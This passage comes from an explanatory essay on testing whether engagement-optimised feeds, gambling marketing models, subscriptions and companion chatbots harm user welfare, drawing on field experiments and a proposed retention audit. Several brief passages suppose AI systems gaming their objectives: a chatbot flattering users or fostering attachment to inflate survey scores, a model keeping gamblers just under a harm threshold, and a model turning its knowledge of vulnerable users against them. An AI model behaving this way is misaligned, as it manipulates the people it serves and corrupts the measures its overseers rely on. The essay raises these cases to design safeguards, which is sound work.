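Answers also depend on how a question is worded. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop often got significantly different answers when they asked people whether they liked a post than when they asked whether it was good for the world. Settings that let people control their feeds avoid this problem, but on most platforms only a few percent of users use them. When Meta let people hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden.

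Outside researchers have tested larger changes to what a feed rewards. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to re-rank Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, most of which promoted posts likely to bridge political divides. Hostility between supporters of the two main American parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. Active time fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their wellbeing didn't measurably change.

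On Bluesky, another social network, engagement-based ranking amplified outrage and political content over eight weeks around the same election. Northwestern (2026) reports that a more diverse feed reduced this amplification without spoiling people's overall experience. Less engagement-driven feeds therefore don't necessarily reduce a platform's use much, but there is little evidence so far that they improve people's lives.

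Training a system on survey answers also rewards it for influencing those answers. A chatbot could flatter people shortly before the survey appears, or make them so attached to it that they give it top marks. A firm therefore needs at least one measure of welfare that it never uses for training or for choosing between versions.

### Leaving out revenue from people at risk

A gambling operator could flag customers who show signs of harm and set its marketing model's objective to count their losses as zero revenue. Sending them free bets would then add nothing to the objective, however long its horizon. No company seems to have published a test of this.

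It could fail if the flag misses people, as Sky Betting's system missed RTM. The model may also learn to keep people just below the threshold. If the flag applies at losses of £5,000 a month, the model gets full credit for a customer who loses £4,900 and none for one who loses £5,100. It also has no incentive to treat flagged customers well, since it gains nothing from them. The operator still keeps what those customers lose, so its managers have a reason to define the at-risk group narrowly.

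Capping how much of each customer's losses the model counts avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require a flag. In the earlier gambling example, the customer who lost £1,000 a month was worth about £5,850 to the operator, and the one with a £50 limit about £840. If the model counts only the first £100 of anyone's monthly losses, the heavy loser is worth about £585 and the limited customer still about £840. A long horizon then favours the limit, but a horizon of one month would still favour the heavy loser. The cap would also make the model undervalue rich customers who can afford their losses, so an operator would be unlikely to adopt it voluntarily.

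### Trials that measure welfare outside the product

The most direct test would be a trial in which copies of one system differ only in their horizon, but no one seems to have run one. Someone independent of the firm would have to follow everyone who entered the trial, including those who stopped using the app, and ask about sleep, money and friendships as well as the product. The app's own surveys can't provide these results because they reach only people who still use it.

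Such a trial has to run for months. Sigerson and colleagues report that on social media, a ranking change can take about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the remaining effect keeps halving each month, a one-week test captures about 15% of the total, a two-week test 28% and a three-month test 88%. Analysing existing records is a poor substitute for a long trial. In a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, methods that relied on such records often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign.

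The trial also has to be large. Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes typically move wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 6,300 people in each group to answer the final survey. Many participants will drop out before then. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey and 3,739 to their last. They found no sign that dropout had biased their results, but in a trial of a companion app, the people who are doing worst may be the least likely to reply.

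### Asking customers to renew

An easier test is to end a subscription unless the customer chooses to continue. *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) reports the full results of the European newspaper experiment that Einav and colleagues mentioned. The experiment offered 1.4 million readers a trial subscription that either renewed automatically at full price or ended unless the reader renewed it. The researchers also varied the price and length of the trial.

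Automatic renewal looked very good at first. Fewer people took the trial, but so many of them failed to cancel that readers offered automatic renewal initially spent 20% to 38% more days subscribed after the trial ended. They hardly used the newspaper's website. The difference in days subscribed shrank over time and had reversed after a year. Automatic renewal reduced take-up during the promotion by 35% and the number of people who ever subscribed over 20 months by 23%.

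Miller and colleagues estimate that a forgetful subscriber had about an 85% chance each month of failing to cancel a subscription they no longer wanted, so cancelling would take between six and seven months on average. But most forgetful readers knew they were forgetful, and many avoided the offer.

This is some of the best evidence for long horizons, but only for a firm that also counts the people its offer deterred. Among those who took the trial and then paid for at least a month, conversion was 1,200% higher with automatic renewal, so a firm that looked only at subscribers' records would have thought automatic renewal was a success.

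A firm could ask a few hundred randomly chosen existing customers to renew actively and see how many do. If 90% renew, inertia explains little of the firm's retention. If 40% do, inertia may explain a great deal, though some people who like a service will miss the message or put off replying. The test doesn't detect dependence, because dependent customers will renew at once.

### Paying people to stop

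Researchers can detect dependence by paying people to take a break from a product and then seeing what they choose. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. These people reported slightly higher wellbeing than the comparison group, and after the experiment they used Facebook less and valued it less. Judged by their preferences after the break, they had previously used Facebook more than they wanted to.

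The amount one person would need to be paid to leave an app can be misleading if their friends stay. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The researchers might later make them a real offer based on their answers, so exaggerating could cost them money. The table gives the average answers from each app's users.

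| Who gives up the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the participant | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The participant, while others on campus get similar offers | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone taking part on campus | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

These are valued products by the first measure, but by the last, the average user would pay to be rid of them. The most common reason people gave for staying was fear of missing out. In their earlier paper, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) found that the apps' overall effect on welfare changed from positive to negative once they counted the harm to non-users. Students may feel this pressure more than older adults, but for anyone who feels it, staying on the app would look like satisfaction over any horizon.

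Companion chatbots depend much less on what other people use, so a break for one person should be more informative. But the people who refuse every offer may be the most dependent, and the experiment would provide no data on how they feel after a break.

### The retention audit

A firm can also check where its retention gains come from. Suppose it tests a new version of its chatbot that has a longer horizon, and 5% of users are at risk, for example because they are severely lonely. The last column of the table gives the number of people who would have to test each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

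| Users | Number | Retention, old version | Retention, new version | Extra users retained | People needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 50 | 60% | 85% | 12.5 | 46 |
| Everyone else | 950 | 60% | 60.5% | 4.75 | 150,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 60% | 61.7% | 17.25 | 12,500 |

About 72% of the gain comes from 5% of the users, although the overall result looks like a modest improvement for everyone. Cunningham and colleagues warn that an apparent 1% change for all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Some platforms told them that they often see large differences between groups, while others thought such differences were rare.

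The concentration is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove harm. Lonely people may stay because the new version helps them. To find out, the firm could compare the wellbeing of at-risk users on the two versions. It would need about 250 at-risk users on each version to detect a change of a quarter of a standard deviation. In a survey of all users, the same change would shrink to about 0.01 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 100,000 people on each version.

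An imperfect flag makes the audit less informative but still useful. If the firm flags 50 people and only 20 of them are at risk, the flagged group still accounts for 30% of the gain. Such errors do more damage if the firm uses the flag to exclude at-risk users from the objective. If it flags and excludes 30 of 50 at-risk users, the 20 it missed still account for just over half of the gain counted in the objective.

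### The data needed to protect people

The audit requires the firm to find out who is vulnerable, and the same information would help a system target them. Miller and colleagues simulated a version of such targeting. They used newspaper readers' earlier behaviour to predict who would fail to foresee their own inertia, then worked out which readers it would be most profitable to offer automatic renewal. The prediction was only weakly related to the most profitable choice. That is reassuring for a newspaper with little information about its readers, but a chatbot that has read someone's messages every night for a year could probably predict much more.

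Using the flag in training is riskier than using it in an audit. If a firm penalises a model for retaining at-risk users, the model has to learn to recognise them, and if the objective later changes, the model could use that skill against them. An audit can keep the flags from the model. An outside body could hold them, match them to the trial's results and give the firm only the totals for each group.

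An audit also needs far fewer labels than excluding at-risk customers from an objective, which requires a firm to classify every customer. To detect the difference in the example, the firm needs about 50 at-risk people on each version, and it could find them by surveying roughly 2,000 volunteers.

A firm can sometimes protect people without deciding who is vulnerable. Cunningham and colleagues describe a proposed change to YouTube's recommender that would reduce the unhealthy content seen by the 5% of users most exposed to it, instead of lowering the average across all users. This requires a record of what people watched but not a diagnosis. The approach would work less well for a companion chatbot, because an hour of conversation may comfort one person and isolate another.

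People who hide how much they use a chatbot are unlikely to volunteer for an audit. If an audit of volunteers finds that most of the gain comes from lonely users, the firm should take that seriously. Failing to find this pattern is weaker evidence, because the people at greatest risk may not have taken part.
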